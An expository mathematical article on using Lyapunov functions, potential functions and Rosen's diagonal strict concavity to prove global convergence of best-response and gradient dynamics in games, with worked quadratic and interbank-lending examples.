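# Lyapunov functions for proving global convergence of best-response and gradient dynamics in games

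## What has to be proved: games, flows and Lyapunov functions

A learning dynamic is a rule by which players change their strategies over time in response to how the others currently play. Under best-response dynamics, each player moves toward the strategy that has the highest payoff against the others' current strategies. Under gradient dynamics, each player moves in the direction that raises their own payoff fastest. Either rule turns a game into a flow, which assigns a direction and speed of change to every combination of strategies. The main question is whether the flow leads to a Nash equilibrium, a combination from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Global convergence means that it does so from every starting point.

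The question matters because the usual case for equilibrium rests on strong assumptions. As Sandholm (2015) points out in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, players would have to understand the whole game and correctly anticipate how everyone else will act, which is a lot to ask of thousands of commuters choosing routes to work. If simple adjustment leads to equilibrium anyway, we can predict equilibrium while assuming less about the players. Explicit formulas for the paths are almost never available, so the standard proof uses a Lyapunov function, named after Aleksandr Lyapunov. This function assigns a single number to the current strategies, and that number keeps falling along every path until the path reaches equilibrium. The energy of a pendulum with friction falls in this way until the pendulum hangs still.

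### Games and best responses

A game consists of a set of players and, for each player i, a strategy set and a payoff function u_i. The payoff function assigns a number to every profile, which is a combination of one strategy per player. In a finite game each player has a finite list of pure strategies, such as Left and Right. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over that list, and a player who uses one earns the expected payoff. In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) write the two-player case with two matrices A and B, so that players using mixed strategies x and y earn xᵀAy and xᵀBy respectively. In other games a strategy is a number, such as a price or an amount of effort. Most of the theory assumes that strategy sets are convex (the line segment between any two allowed strategies contains only allowed strategies), and much of it assumes that they are compact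 (here, closed and bounded).

A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's payoff against the others' current strategies. A player can have several best responses. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies.

A coordination game shows how ties arise. Two players each choose Left or Right, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The first player chooses Left with probability p, and the second with probability q. The first player's expected payoff is pq + (1−p)(1−q), which equals p(2q−1) + 1 − q. So the first player's best response is p = 1 when q is above ½ and p = 0 when q is below ½. When q is ½, every p is a best response. The game has three Nash equilibria: both play Left, both play Right, or both choose Left with probability ½.

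### The two flows

Write x for the whole profile, x_−i for the strategies of everyone except player i, and a prime for the rate of change over time. Best-response dynamics is the law

x_i′ ∈ BR_i(x_−i) − x_i, for every player i,

where BR_i(x_−i) is the set of player i's best responses. Gilboa and Matsui introduced it in 1991, and Hofbauer gave it this form in 1995. One reading is that each player stands for a large population in which, at each moment, a small fraction of members revise their strategy and switch to a best response. As long as the best response b stays the same and has no rival, the path has an explicit formula, x(t) = (1−e^−t)·b + e^−t·x(0). It runs straight toward b and covers about 63 percent of the remaining distance in each unit of time. On the way it may enter a region where something else is best, and there it turns.

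The law uses the sign ∈ ("is an element of") because a player may have several tied best responses, in which case it allows a set of velocities instead of one. Mathematicians call such a law a differential inclusion. A solution is a continuous path with bounded speed whose velocity lies in the allowed set at almost every moment. Solutions exist from every starting point if payoffs are continuous, strategy sets are compact and convex, and each player's best responses always form a convex set. *Best Response Dynamics for Continuous Zero-Sum Games* (Hofbauer and Sorin, 2006) uses this fact for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

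Best-response dynamics can have several solutions from the same starting point. If both players in the coordination game start with probability one half on each action, they may stay there forever, move toward Left immediately, or wait any length of time and then move toward Left. A proof of global convergence therefore has to cover every solution from every starting point. The rest points, where the dynamics allow zero velocity, are exactly the Nash equilibria, but a path can leave a rest point, as in this example.

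Gradient dynamics needs payoffs with derivatives. Its law, away from the edges of the strategy sets, is

x_i′ = ∂u_i/∂x_i, for every player i.

The vector that stacks all these partial derivatives is called the pseudo-gradient because it is not, in general, the gradient of a single function. Each player climbs their own payoff, which also changes as the other players adjust their strategies. *Learning with minimal information in continuous games* (2018) traces the study of such systems to Arrow and Hurwicz in 1960 and to Rosen's *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (1965). They studied concave games, in which each payoff is a concave function of the player's own strategy.

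The law needs a correction at the edge of a strategy set, where it can push a profile outside the set. For example, if effort cannot be negative and a player at zero effort has a payoff that decreases with effort, the raw law would push effort below zero. The projected law replaces the raw velocity with the closest velocity that keeps the profile inside the set, which in this case is zero. The velocity can therefore jump when a path reaches the boundary, so the usual theorems on differential equations, which assume a continuous right-hand side, do not apply directly. *Adaptive Learning in Two-Player Stackelberg Games with Application to Network Security* (2021) takes the standard approach of defining a solution as a path that stays in the set and satisfies the projected law at almost every moment. For a version of this flow in games with large populations, Sandholm reports that each starting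 point has exactly one path forward, so the difficulty with ties does not return.

In a concave game, the rest points of the projected flow are again exactly the Nash equilibria. *A Passivity-Based Approach to Nash Equilibrium Seeking over Networks* (2017) relies on this fact. At a rest point, no player's payoff slopes upward in any direction allowed to that player, which guarantees a maximum when the payoff is concave. Without concavity, a rest point need not be an equilibrium. For example, a player with payoff x² on the interval from −1 to 1 has a rest point at x = 0, where the payoff is lowest.

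### What "converges" can mean

A set of states is Lyapunov stable if paths that start close enough to it stay close to it forever. It is attracting if all paths that start near it approach it, and globally attracting if all paths do, wherever they start. Neither property implies the other. Sandholm (2013), in *Technical supplement to "Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics"*, gives the example of a flow that runs clockwise around a circle and stops at a single rest point. Every path converges to that point, so it is attracting, but it is not stable because a path that starts just past it goes all the way round before returning. A set with both properties is asymptotically stable, or globally asymptotically stable if the attraction is global.

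A global attractor satisfies a stricter condition. It is a compact, invariant set that the flow approaches uniformly. Invariant means that through each point of the set runs a path that stays in the set for all past and future time. Uniformly means that for any distance ε there is one time T after which every path, wherever it began, is within ε of the set. *On Some Global and Unilateral Adaptive Dynamics* (Sorin, 2011) uses the coordination game to show that uniformity can fail even when every path approaches the equilibria. Choose any large T. One solution stays at the half-and-half equilibrium until ln 2 time units before T and then moves toward Left. At time T both players choose Left with probability ¾, well away from all three equilibria. Since T was arbitrary, no single waiting time works for all paths. The smallest global attractor here is the whole diagonal p = q, and most of its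 points are not equilibria. A learning rule that moves in small discrete steps tracks the flow closely only over bounded stretches of time, so a uniform T makes it much easier to prove that the flow's convergence carries over to the rule.

Proving that every path approaches the set of equilibria does not always prove that every path has a limit. The two are equivalent when the equilibria are isolated points, since a path cannot stay close to the set and still move from one point to another. When the equilibria form a curve, a path might in principle get ever closer to the curve while drifting along it forever. *Convergence in Games with Continua of Equilibria* (Bervoets and Faure, 2018) studies this problem in a game of local public goods, where players on a network choose how much effort to make and also benefit from their neighbours' effort. In the smallest case, two linked players each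 want total effort to be 1, so each one's best response is to supply whatever the other does not. Every split (α, 1−α) with α between 0 and 1 is a Nash equilibrium. Near these equilibria, best-response dynamics gives both players the same velocity, 1 − x₁ − x₂. The difference between their efforts therefore never changes, and a path from (0.2, 0.4) goes to (0.4, 0.6) and stops. For the game on a general network, a Lyapunov function alone would show only that paths approach the set of equilibria. Bervoets and Faure proved that every path has a limit on every network by comparing the directions in which the flow can move near an equilibrium with the directions in which the equilibrium set extends. If the two have no direction in common, the path cannot drift.

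### Lyapunov's theorem and LaSalle's principle

Let L be a smooth function of the profile and let V(x) be the velocity of the flow at x. By the chain rule, L changes along a path at the rate

dL/dt = ∇L(x) · V(x).

The right-hand side depends only on the current profile, so one can work it out without solving for the path.

The form of Lyapunov's theorem most useful for games assumes a flow with continuous velocity that never leaves a compact set X of profiles. Let A be a closed subset of X, such as the set of Nash equilibria, and let L be zero on A and positive everywhere else. If dL/dt ≤ 0 throughout X, then A is Lyapunov stable. If dL/dt < 0 at every profile outside A, then A is globally asymptotically stable.

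The edge of any neighbourhood of A is compact and does not touch A, so L has a positive minimum c on it. A path that starts inside the neighbourhood with L below c can never cross the edge, since L would have to rise to do so, and therefore A is stable. For convergence, the profiles where L is at least c form a compact set on which dL/dt is continuous and negative, so there it is at most −δ for some positive δ. Along any path, L therefore falls below c within (maximum of L)/δ units of time and stays below c afterwards. Since c can be arbitrarily small, the path approaches A. The time bound is the same for all paths, so the approach is uniform.

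In some games the strategy set is unbounded because a price or quantity can be any number. The theorem then requires L to be radially unbounded, meaning that L grows without limit as the profile goes to infinity in any direction. This makes each set {L ≤ c} bounded. A path cannot leave the set {L ≤ c} in which it starts, so the proof above works inside that set. Without this condition, a path could go to infinity while L decreased toward some positive value.

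The derivative is often zero at profiles that are not equilibria, and Lyapunov's theorem then yields stability but not convergence. LaSalle (1966), in *An Invariance Principle in the Theory of Stability*, showed what one can still conclude. Suppose a path stays in a bounded region where dL/dt ≤ 0. Let E be the set of points in the region (edge included) where dL/dt = 0, and let M be the largest invariant subset of E, the points through which a path can run without ever leaving E. Then the path approaches M. A convenient choice of region is the set where L is below some constant, provided that set is bounded, because paths that start there stay there.

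The proof uses the path's limit points, the points it comes arbitrarily close to at arbitrarily late times. L never rises along the path and is bounded below in a bounded region, so it converges to some value ℓ, and L equals ℓ at every limit point. The path keeps returning near any limit point z, and each time it closely follows the path that starts at z for a while, so every point on the path from z is also a limit point. L therefore equals ℓ all along the path from z, so its derivative there is zero and that path lies in E. The limit points thus form an invariant set inside E, so they belong to M. The argument doesn't require L to be positive or to vanish at the equilibrium, so a function that rises toward a maximum works equally well after a change of sign.

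The argument assumes that the law of motion does not change with time. LaSalle's example is a spring with friction, x″ + p(t)x′ + x = 0, whose energy falls whenever it moves. If the friction p(t) is a positive constant, the spring can come to rest only at 0. If the friction grows as 2 + e^t, one solution is x(t) = 1 + e^−t, which slows down and converges to 1, even though the only equilibrium is 0.

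The velocity is not continuous in best-response dynamics or projected gradient dynamics, so the proofs need more care. The survey *Agentic Markets* (2025) notes that Lyapunov's theory and LaSalle's principle both have counterparts for differential inclusions. The main change is that L has to fall along every solution, including those that leave a tie in different directions. An inequality such as dL/dt ≤ −L helps a good deal because it directly gives L(t) ≤ e^−t·L(0), and so a rate of convergence and a uniform waiting time, without appealing to continuity.

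### A game small enough to solve by hand

A two-player game with quadratic payoffs is simple enough that one can check any Lyapunov argument against the exact answer. Let the players choose real numbers x and y, with payoffs

u₁ = −x²/2 + a·x·y and u₂ = −y²/2 + b·x·y.

The constants a and b measure how strongly each player reacts to the other. The first player's payoff has slope a·y − x in x, so gradient dynamics gives x′ = a·y − x. That payoff is strictly concave in x, with a single maximum at x = a·y, so best-response dynamics also gives x′ = a·y − x. The same reasoning applies to the second player, and both flows are

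x′ = a·y − x, y′ = b·x − y.

The gradient and best-response laws coincide because the payoffs have curvature 1. If the quadratic term were −c·x²/2 instead of −x²/2, the gradient law would be x′ = a·y − c·x and the best-response law would be x′ = (a/c)·y − x.

The flow is linear, and its matrix has rows (−1, a) and (b, −1). An eigenvalue λ satisfies (λ + 1)² = ab, so the eigenvalues are

λ = −1 ± √(ab).

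A linear flow carries every path to the origin exactly when all eigenvalues have negative real part. Here that means ab < 1.

The product ab measures the strength of the feedback between the players. A change of size ε in x changes the second player's best response by bε, which changes the first player's by abε. If ab lies between 0 and 1, each round of reaction is weaker than the last and the paths settle without oscillating. If ab is negative, the reaction opposes the original change, the eigenvalues are complex with real part −1, and the paths spiral into the origin however large the reactions are.

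At ab = 1, one eigenvalue is zero and every point on the line x = a·y is a Nash equilibrium. The quantity x + a·y stays constant along each path, so each path converges to a limit that depends on its starting point. The two-player public good game is the case a = b = −1, if we shift the origin and ignore the constraint that efforts cannot be negative.

For ab > 1 the origin is still the only Nash equilibrium, since x = a·y and y = b·x imply x = ab·x and hence x = y = 0. But one eigenvalue is now positive, so only paths on one particular line converge to the origin, and all others run off to infinity. Uniqueness of the equilibrium therefore does not imply convergence to it, and no choice of L can prove global convergence in this case.

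Bounding the strategies would not make the origin globally stable. With a = b = 2 and both strategies restricted to the interval from −1 to 1, each player's payoff at (1, 1) still increases with their own strategy, but neither player can go higher. The corner is therefore a Nash equilibrium, as is (−1, −1), and the projection keeps the gradient dynamics there. The origin remains an equilibrium, but almost every path leaves it. The two dynamics also differ once the limits bind. At (0, 0.8), the first player's best response is 1, the upper limit, so best-response dynamics moves x at speed 1, while gradient dynamics moves it at speed 1.6.

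### The order of work

A convergence proof begins with the choice of flow, because a function that decreases along one flow may increase along another. One then chooses a candidate Lyapunov function L, differentiates it along the flow, and finds where the derivative vanishes. Lyapunov's theorem or LaSalle's principle determines what can be concluded about convergence.

Take the quadratic game with a = 3 and b = −1, where the two flows agree. A natural candidate is half the squared distance to the equilibrium, L = (x² + y²)/2. Its derivative along the flow is

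x(3y − x) + y(−x − y) = −(x − y)².

This is never positive, but it vanishes on the whole diagonal x = y, where only the origin is an equilibrium, so Lyapunov's theorem gives only stability. On the diagonal the dynamics are x′ = 2x and y′ = −2x, so a path that touches it anywhere except the origin leaves at once, and the largest invariant set on the diagonal is the origin. Since L is radially unbounded, every path stays in a bounded disc, and LaSalle's principle gives convergence to the origin from every starting point. The eigenvalues, −1 ± i√3, have negative real parts, which confirms the result.

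The same steps appear in current work on much larger games, such as *Interbank Lending Games* (2026), which studies banks that lend to one another. The paper builds its candidate Lyapunov function from a potential function, a single function that captures every player's incentive to change strategy. The proof shows that the candidate is radially unbounded and that its derivative is negative everywhere except at the unique equilibrium, and concludes that best-response dynamics converges from any starting point.

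The hard step is choosing a candidate function. If a is 4 instead of 3 in the example, the eigenvalues become −1 ± 2i, so every path still spirals into the origin. But the derivative of the same L becomes −x² − y² + 3xy, which is positive along the diagonal. The squared distance to equilibrium therefore sometimes grows, and L cannot be used to prove convergence. Researchers know which function to try for several families of games. Outside them, as *Stability Beyond Minty* (2026) observes, a closed-form Lyapunov function is generally not available.

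## Use the potential function, if the game has one

The easiest games to handle are potential games, in which one function of the profile, called the potential, tracks every player's incentive to move. Monderer and Shapley named them in 1996. If all players keep moving in directions that raise their own payoffs, the potential keeps rising. Its maximum minus its current value is then a natural candidate for L. *Hierarchical Decision-Making in Population Games* (2025), for example, uses this difference. The proof still has to establish how fast the potential rises and whether it can stop rising anywhere other than at an equilibrium.

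### Exact, weighted and ordinal potentials

A function P of the profile is a weighted potential if there are positive constants w_i, one per player, such that

u_i(z_i, x_−i) − u_i(x_i, x_−i) = w_i·[P(z_i, x_−i) − P(x_i, x_−i)]

for every player i, every two strategies x_i and z_i, and every x_−i. If all the weights equal 1, P is an exact potential: when one player moves and the others stay put, P changes by exactly as much as the mover's payoff. An ordinal potential has to match only the sign of the change, so P rises if and only if the mover's payoff rises. When all players receive the same payoff, as in the coordination game with Left and Right, that payoff is itself an exact potential.

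There is a simple test for an exact potential when strategies are numbers in an interval and payoffs have continuous second derivatives. One exists if and only if

∂²u_i/∂x_j∂x_i = ∂²u_j/∂x_i∂x_j

for every pair of players at every profile. In words, a small increase in j's strategy must change i's payoff slope by as much as a small increase in i's strategy changes j's. The condition is necessary because an exact potential has the pseudo-gradient as its gradient, and the mixed second derivatives of a function do not depend on the order of differentiation. It is sufficient because a vector field with symmetric derivatives on a product of intervals is always the gradient of some function. One finds P by integrating the pseudo-gradient along any path from a fixed profile.

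For a weighted potential, the cross-derivatives must match after each player's payoff is divided by that player's weight, as Ewerhart (2017) notes in *Ordinal Potentials in Smooth Games*. For two players, this means the ratio of the two cross-derivatives is the same positive number everywhere.

In the quadratic game, where the best responses are a·y and b·x, the cross-derivatives are a and b. If both are positive, a weighted potential is

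P = −(b/2)x² − (a/2)y² + ab·xy.

The potential's slope in x is b·(a·y − x), which is b times the first player's payoff slope, and its slope in y is a times the second player's. The weights are therefore w₁ = 1/b and w₂ = 1/a. With a = 4 and b = 0.2, the potential is −0.1x² − 2y² + 0.8xy and the weights are 5 and 0.25.

If a and b have opposite signs, no positive weights can make the cross-derivatives match, and there is no ordinal potential either. Suppose a = 3 and b = −1, and start at x = −1, y = 1. The first player gains by switching to x = 1. The second then gains by switching to y = −1, the first by returning to x = −1, and the second by returning to y = 1. An ordinal potential would have to increase at every step yet return to its starting value, which is impossible. Ewerhart proves more generally that in a smooth game with an ordinal potential, two players' best responses cannot slope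 in opposite directions at an interior equilibrium where each player's payoff has a negative second derivative in that player's own strategy. This game still converges from every starting point, as the squared distance showed, so the absence of a potential rules out this method of proof but not convergence.

### How fast the potential rises

By the chain rule, P changes at the rate Σ_i ∂P/∂x_i · x_i′. Under gradient dynamics x_i′ equals ∂u_i/∂x_i, and the definition of a weighted potential gives ∂P/∂x_i = (1/w_i)·∂u_i/∂x_i. Away from the edges of the strategy sets, therefore,

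dP/dt = Σ_i (1/w_i)·(∂u_i/∂x_i)².

At the edge of a player's strategy set, the projection removes the part of the payoff gradient that points outward. This part is perpendicular to the remaining velocity, so the formula still holds there with x_i′ in place of ∂u_i/∂x_i, and P rises whenever any player moves.

Gradient dynamics follows the steepest ascent of P when all the weights are equal. When they are unequal, it does so only if distance is measured on a different scale for each player. *Riemannian Game Dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2016) extends this idea to a large family of population dynamics, each of which follows the steepest ascent of the potential under its own measure of distance, which may vary from state to state.

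Best-response dynamics needs one more assumption, that P is concave in each player's own strategy. Let b_i be a best response of player i, so that x_i′ = b_i − x_i. A concave function lies below its tangents, so the slope of P at x_i, multiplied by the step b_i − x_i, is at least the change in P that the whole step would produce. Adding up over the players gives

dP/dt ≥ Σ_i (1/w_i)·[u_i(b_i, x_−i) − u_i(x)].

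Each bracket is the amount player i would gain by switching immediately to a best response. With an exact potential the weights all equal 1, so P rises at least as fast as the sum of these gains. A concave game satisfies the extra assumption automatically, because P as a function of x_i alone is u_i/w_i plus a constant. In a finite game each payoff is linear in the player's own mixed strategy, so the inequality becomes an equality.

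The bound holds no matter which tied best response a player moves toward, so it covers every solution of the differential inclusion. The gains vary continuously with the profile, even where the best response jumps, and they are all zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

In the game with a = 4 and b = 0.2, the two dynamics coincide. At the profile (1, 1), the velocities are x′ = 3 and y′ = −0.8, so the gradient formula gives dP/dt = 0.2·9 + 4·0.64 = 4.36. The players could gain 4.5 and 0.32, or 0.9 and 1.28 after weighting. The weighted gains sum to 2.18, exactly half the true rate. The factor of two comes from the curvature of the quadratic payoffs, which is not included in the tangent argument.

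An ordinal potential supports neither formula, because it gives the direction of a player's incentive but not its size. Ewerhart's example has payoffs −(x + y)² for the first player and −(x + y)⁶ for the second. The function P = −(x + y)² is an ordinal potential, and so is (P + 1)³, since cubing preserves order. But the second function has zero slope wherever P = −1, so it momentarily stops rising on the line x + y = 1, although both players would gain there by lowering their strategies. LaSalle's principle can handle this. A harder case is a game with continuous payoffs that has an ordinal potential but no continuous one, because Lyapunov's theorem then can't be applied to any of its potentials. Ewerhart credits Voorneveld with discovering such games.

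There is also no complete test for ordinal potentials in terms of derivatives. Ewerhart's necessary condition is that at any interior equilibrium with non-zero cross-derivatives, some positive weights make the cross-derivatives match. The weights may differ between equilibria.

### What strict concavity adds

Suppose now that P is smooth and concave in the whole profile, not just in each player's own strategy, and that the strategy sets are compact and convex. Then the Nash equilibria are exactly the maximisers of P, a fact that *Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs* (2026) also uses for large populations. Every maximiser is an equilibrium, because a player who could gain by moving would raise P. Conversely, let x be an equilibrium and z any other profile. No player's payoff slopes upward from x_i toward z_i, so P does not slope upward in any of these directions either.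 Because P is smooth, its slope from x toward z is the sum of these single-player slopes, so it is not positive. Since P is concave, P(z) cannot exceed P(x).

An equilibrium can fail to maximise P if P is only concave or only smooth. Suppose two players choose numbers x and y between 0 and 1, and each earns the smaller of the two. The common payoff min(x, y) is a concave potential with a kink along the diagonal. Every profile (t, t) is an equilibrium, because neither player can raise the minimum alone, but only (1, 1) maximises P. The coordination game has a smooth potential, pq + (1−p)(1−q), that is not concave. Its half-and-half equilibrium is a saddle point, where the potential rises in some directions and falls in others.

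If P is strictly concave, it has only one maximiser, because P would be higher at the midpoint between two maximisers. This maximiser x* is then the game's only equilibrium and the only rest point of both dynamics. The function L = P(x*) − P(x) is zero at x*, positive elsewhere, and decreases along both dynamics at every other profile.

For best-response dynamics, strict concavity also makes each best response unique and continuous, so Lyapunov's theorem applies as stated and x* is a global attractor. For gradient dynamics the velocity can jump at an edge, but concavity supplies a bound that avoids the problem. Let D be the largest distance between two profiles, and take an exact potential. By concavity, L is at most the slope of P toward x* multiplied by the distance to x*. The projection does not reduce this product, because it removes only a component that points out of the set. So L is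 at most D times the speed of the path. The potential rises at the square of that speed, so

dL/dt ≤ −(L/D)², and hence L(t) ≤ D²/t.

The waiting time is the same for all starting points, as a global attractor requires. A weighted potential gives the same result if one rescales each player's distances by the weights.

This bound does not require strict concavity. Concavity alone is enough for every path to approach the set of maximisers, and strict concavity reduces that set to a point. *Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin, 2005) proves the version of Lyapunov's theorem that covers best-response dynamics with ties.

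On an unbounded strategy set, a strictly concave function may have no maximum (−e^x, for example). If it has one, its upper level sets are bounded, so L is radially unbounded and the argument still holds.

For the quadratic game with positive a and b, the second derivatives of P are −b and −a, and the cross-derivative is ab. P is strictly concave exactly when the product of the first two exceeds the square of the third, that is, when ab > (ab)², or ab < 1. The eigenvalues gave the same exact condition for convergence, so the potential proves convergence in every case where it occurs. With a = 4 and b = 0.2, the product ab is 0.8, and every path converges to the origin. The squared distance to the origin would not have shown this. At (1, 1), half the squared distance grows at the rate 3 − 0.8 = 2.2, because the first player overreacts to y and moves away from zero, while the potential rises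 along the whole path. Convergence is slow because the eigenvalues are −1 ± √0.8, or about −0.11 and −1.89, so along the slow direction a path covers about a tenth of the remaining distance in each unit of time.

### Flat tops and paths that circle

At ab = 1 the potential becomes −(b/2)(x − a·y)². It is still concave, but every point on the line x = a·y maximizes it. The two-player public good game also has a line of maximizers. Its potential, in the form Bervoets and Faure use, is s − s²/2, where s is the players' total effort. It is highest wherever s = 1, however the players divide the effort.

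Their function is a best-response potential, meaning that each player's best response is the choice that maximises P given what the others do. That is enough for best-response dynamics, because the tangent argument uses P directly rather than the payoffs, but not for gradient dynamics, which depend on the slopes of the payoffs.

A flat top weakens the conclusion from convergence to a point to convergence to a set, but gradient dynamics with a concave exact potential still converges to a point. Let m be any maximiser. By the same concavity argument as before, the velocity of the path never points away from m, so the distance to m never increases. A path that comes arbitrarily close to some maximiser at late times must therefore stay close to it, and so converges to it. This distance argument fails for best-response dynamics, which does not follow the slope of P, so Bervoets and Faure had to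 compare the directions of the flow with those of the equilibrium set. One can also add a small strictly concave term to the payoffs, which makes the maximiser unique but shifts the equilibrium slightly.

Without concavity, a smooth potential does not even guarantee that a gradient path settles down. Suppose that two players choose the coordinates of a point in the plane and both earn P. Let r be the distance of the point from the origin and φ its angle, write q = 1/(1 − r²), and set

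P = −e^−q·[1 − A·sin(φ − q)], with A = 4r⁴/(4r⁴ + (1 − r²)⁴),

for r below 1, and P = 0 for r at or above 1. The factor e^−q and all its derivatives vanish as r approaches 1, so the two pieces join smoothly. P is negative inside the unit circle, so every profile on the circle gives both players their highest possible payoff and is a Nash equilibrium. By substituting φ = q into the gradient law, one can check that a path which starts on this curve stays on it. Along it r increases toward 1, q grows without limit, and the angle grows with it. The path winds around the circle infinitely often, ever closer to it, while the potential rises to its maximum. It approaches the set of equilibria and never settles on any of them.

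The condition that rules this out carries the name of Stanisław Łojasiewicz. Near a point z where the gradient of P vanishes, it requires constants c > 0 and θ, with θ at least ½ and below 1, such that

|∇P(x)| ≥ c·|P(x) − P(z)|^θ.

Suppose that a gradient path of an exact potential P, away from the edges, comes arbitrarily close to z, and let h = P(z) − P be the height still to climb. Suppose also that P is not too flat near z relative to h, meaning that |∇P| ≥ c·h^θ for some c > 0 and 0 < θ < 1. The path moves at speed |∇P| and h falls at the rate |∇P|², so by the chain rule h^(1−θ) falls at a rate of at least c(1−θ)·|∇P|. The remaining length of the path is therefore at most h^(1−θ)/(c(1−θ)). This bound shrinks to zero as the path nears z, so the path converges to z.

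The public good potential satisfies the condition with θ = ½ and c = 2. The spiral example fails it. The slope along the path and the height still to climb are both about e^−q, but the condition requires the slope to be at least a constant times e^−θq with θ below 1, which is much larger than e^−q when q is large. Łojasiewicz proved in the 1960s that the condition holds for every analytic function, meaning one that equals its power series near each point. Polynomials are analytic, so potentials built from polynomial payoffs cannot produce such a spiral.

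Even if every path converges, it may converge to an equilibrium other than the one of interest. If each player's payoff is concave in their own strategy, the potential's stationary points are the Nash equilibria. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (2026) proves this equivalence, then uses the potential in a Lyapunov argument. Some stationary points may be saddles, and an increasing potential does not by itself rule out convergence to them. However, *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games* (Swenson, Murray and Kar, 2017) shows that in almost every finite potential game, best-response dynamics reaches a pure equilibrium from almost every starting point.

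### A full example: banks that lend to one another

*Interbank Lending Games* applies the whole method to a market of realistic shape. There are m lending banks, and lender i has a budget c_i. There are n borrowing banks, and borrower j has a demand d_j. A lender chooses how much to lend to each borrower, s_ij, subject to its budget. The central bank sets a lowest and a highest interest rate, r_min and r_max. A borrower pays r_max if it receives nothing, and the rate falls in proportion to the total supply S_j, reaching r_min when supply equals demand. With R = r_max − r_min, a lender's payoff, counted as income above what the central bank would pay on a deposit, is

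u_i = R·Σ_j s_ij·(1 − S_j/d_j).

If another bank lends one more unit to borrower j, the slope of u_i in s_ij falls by R/d_j, and the effect in the other direction is the same. The cross-derivatives are symmetric, so there is an exact potential:

Φ = R·Σ_j [S_j − (S_j² + Σ_i s_ij²)/(2d_j)].

The sum of the individual squares s_ij² makes Φ strictly concave. Without it, Φ would depend only on total supply, and many strategy profiles would maximise it. Budgets make the strategy set compact, so Φ has exactly one maximiser, which is the only Nash equilibrium. The paper also gives this equilibrium in closed form. Banks with small budgets lend everything they have, the others all lend the same amount, each bank divides its loans in proportion to the borrowers' demands, and every borrower pays the same rate.

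The smallest interesting case has one borrower with a demand of 90 and two lenders with budgets of 10 and 100. Each bank's best response to the other's loan s is the smaller of (90 − s)/2 and its own budget. At equilibrium the small bank lends 10 and the large one 40. Suppose both start at zero and follow best-response dynamics. The small bank's best response is always its full budget, so it lends 10(1 − e^−t). The large bank's best response starts at 45 and drops toward 40 as the small bank lends more, so it lends 40(1 − e^−t) + 5t·e^−t. At the start Φ rises at the rate 55R, while the two banks' possible gains sum to about 31R, as the inequality requires.

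The paper's convergence proof takes V = Φ(s*) − Φ(s), where s* is the equilibrium, and uses the tangent argument to show that V falls whenever some lender is not playing a best response. This central step and the theorem are correct, but the printed proof does not check every hypothesis properly.

- **Unbounded strategies.** The paper asserts that V is radially unbounded. The condition has no role here, because budgets make the strategy set compact.

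- **Continuity.** The paper says that the law of motion is continuously differentiable because a bank's best response depends only on the other banks' strategies. That does not follow, and it is false. In the two-bank example the small bank's best response is 10 until its rival lends 70 and then begins to fall, with a kink at 70. The best response is, however, the nearest point in the budget set to a target that is linear in the others' loans, under a suitably scaled distance. This makes it Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the other banks' loans. A Lipschitz law is enough to guarantee exactly one path from each starting point.

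- **Equilibria and maximisers.** The paper cites Monderer and Shapley for the claim that equilibria and local maxima of the potential correspond in every potential game. The half-and-half equilibrium of the coordination game is a counterexample. For the lending game the claim holds because Φ is smooth and concave and each bank's budget constraint involves only its own loans.

- **The last inference.** To conclude that V falls everywhere except at s*, one needs to know that at any other profile some bank is not playing a best response. The paper states the converse, that a profile at which some bank is not playing a best response differs from s*. The missing direction follows from the uniqueness of the equilibrium, which the paper has already established.

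## Without a potential: weighted squared distance for gradient dynamics

The quadratic game with a = 4 and b = −1 has no potential, and the squared distance to equilibrium is not a Lyapunov function for it, although every path converges. One can fix this by weighting one player's distance more heavily than the other's. In 1965 Rosen found a condition on the pseudo-gradient, with one positive weight per player, under which a game has a single equilibrium and a gradient flow converges to it from every starting point, even without a potential.

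### Diagonal strict concavity

Rosen proved that every concave game on compact convex strategy sets has at least one Nash equilibrium. Concavity alone guarantees little more. For example, the quadratic game with a = b = 2 on the interval from −1 to 1 is concave but has three equilibria, the origin and two corners.

Write v_i(x) for the gradient of player i's payoff with respect to that player's own strategy, and give each player a weight r_i > 0. The game is diagonally strictly concave for these weights if, for every two different profiles x and y,

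Σ_i r_i·(x_i − y_i)·(v_i(x) − v_i(y)) < 0.

The meaning is easier to see after rearranging:

Σ_i r_i·(y_i − x_i)·v_i(x) + Σ_i r_i·(x_i − y_i)·v_i(y) > 0.

The first sum measures how strongly the players' payoffs at x pull them toward y, and the second how strongly the payoffs at y pull them toward x. Either sum may be negative, but the total must be positive.

With only one player, this condition is ordinary strict concavity. With several, if two profiles differ only in player i's strategy, all other terms vanish, so each u_i must be strictly concave in player i's own strategy. That is not enough. In the game with a = b = 2, each player's payoff slope is 1 at the corner (1, 1) and −1 at the corner (−1, −1). For these two profiles, the left side of the definition is 4(r₁ + r₂), which is positive for any weights, so the condition fails.

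The strictly concave potentials of the previous section are a special case. If P is a smooth weighted potential with weights w_i, setting r_i = 1/w_i turns the left side into (x − y)·(∇P(x) − ∇P(y)), which is negative for all x ≠ y exactly when P is strictly concave.

Rosen gave a sufficient test that uses derivatives and avoids checking every pair of profiles. Let G(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the weighted pseudo-gradient. When each strategy is a single number, its entry in row i and column j is r_i·∂²u_i/∂x_j∂x_i. If the symmetric matrix G + Gᵀ is negative definite at every profile (zᵀ(G + Gᵀ)z < 0 for every non-zero z), the game is diagonally strictly concave. This is because the left side of the definition is the integral, along the straight line from y to x, of a positive multiple of (x − y)ᵀ(G + Gᵀ)(x − y), which is negative at every point on the line.

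A weighted potential requires the weighted cross-effects between two players to be equal, whereas the condition on G + Gᵀ requires only that their sum be small compared with the curvature of each player's payoff in their own strategy. Cross-effects of opposite sign rule out a potential, but they make this condition easier to satisfy because they offset each other in the sum.

The matrix test is stricter than the condition. A single player with payoff −x⁴ satisfies the condition, but the second derivative of the payoff is zero at x = 0, so the matrix is not negative definite there.

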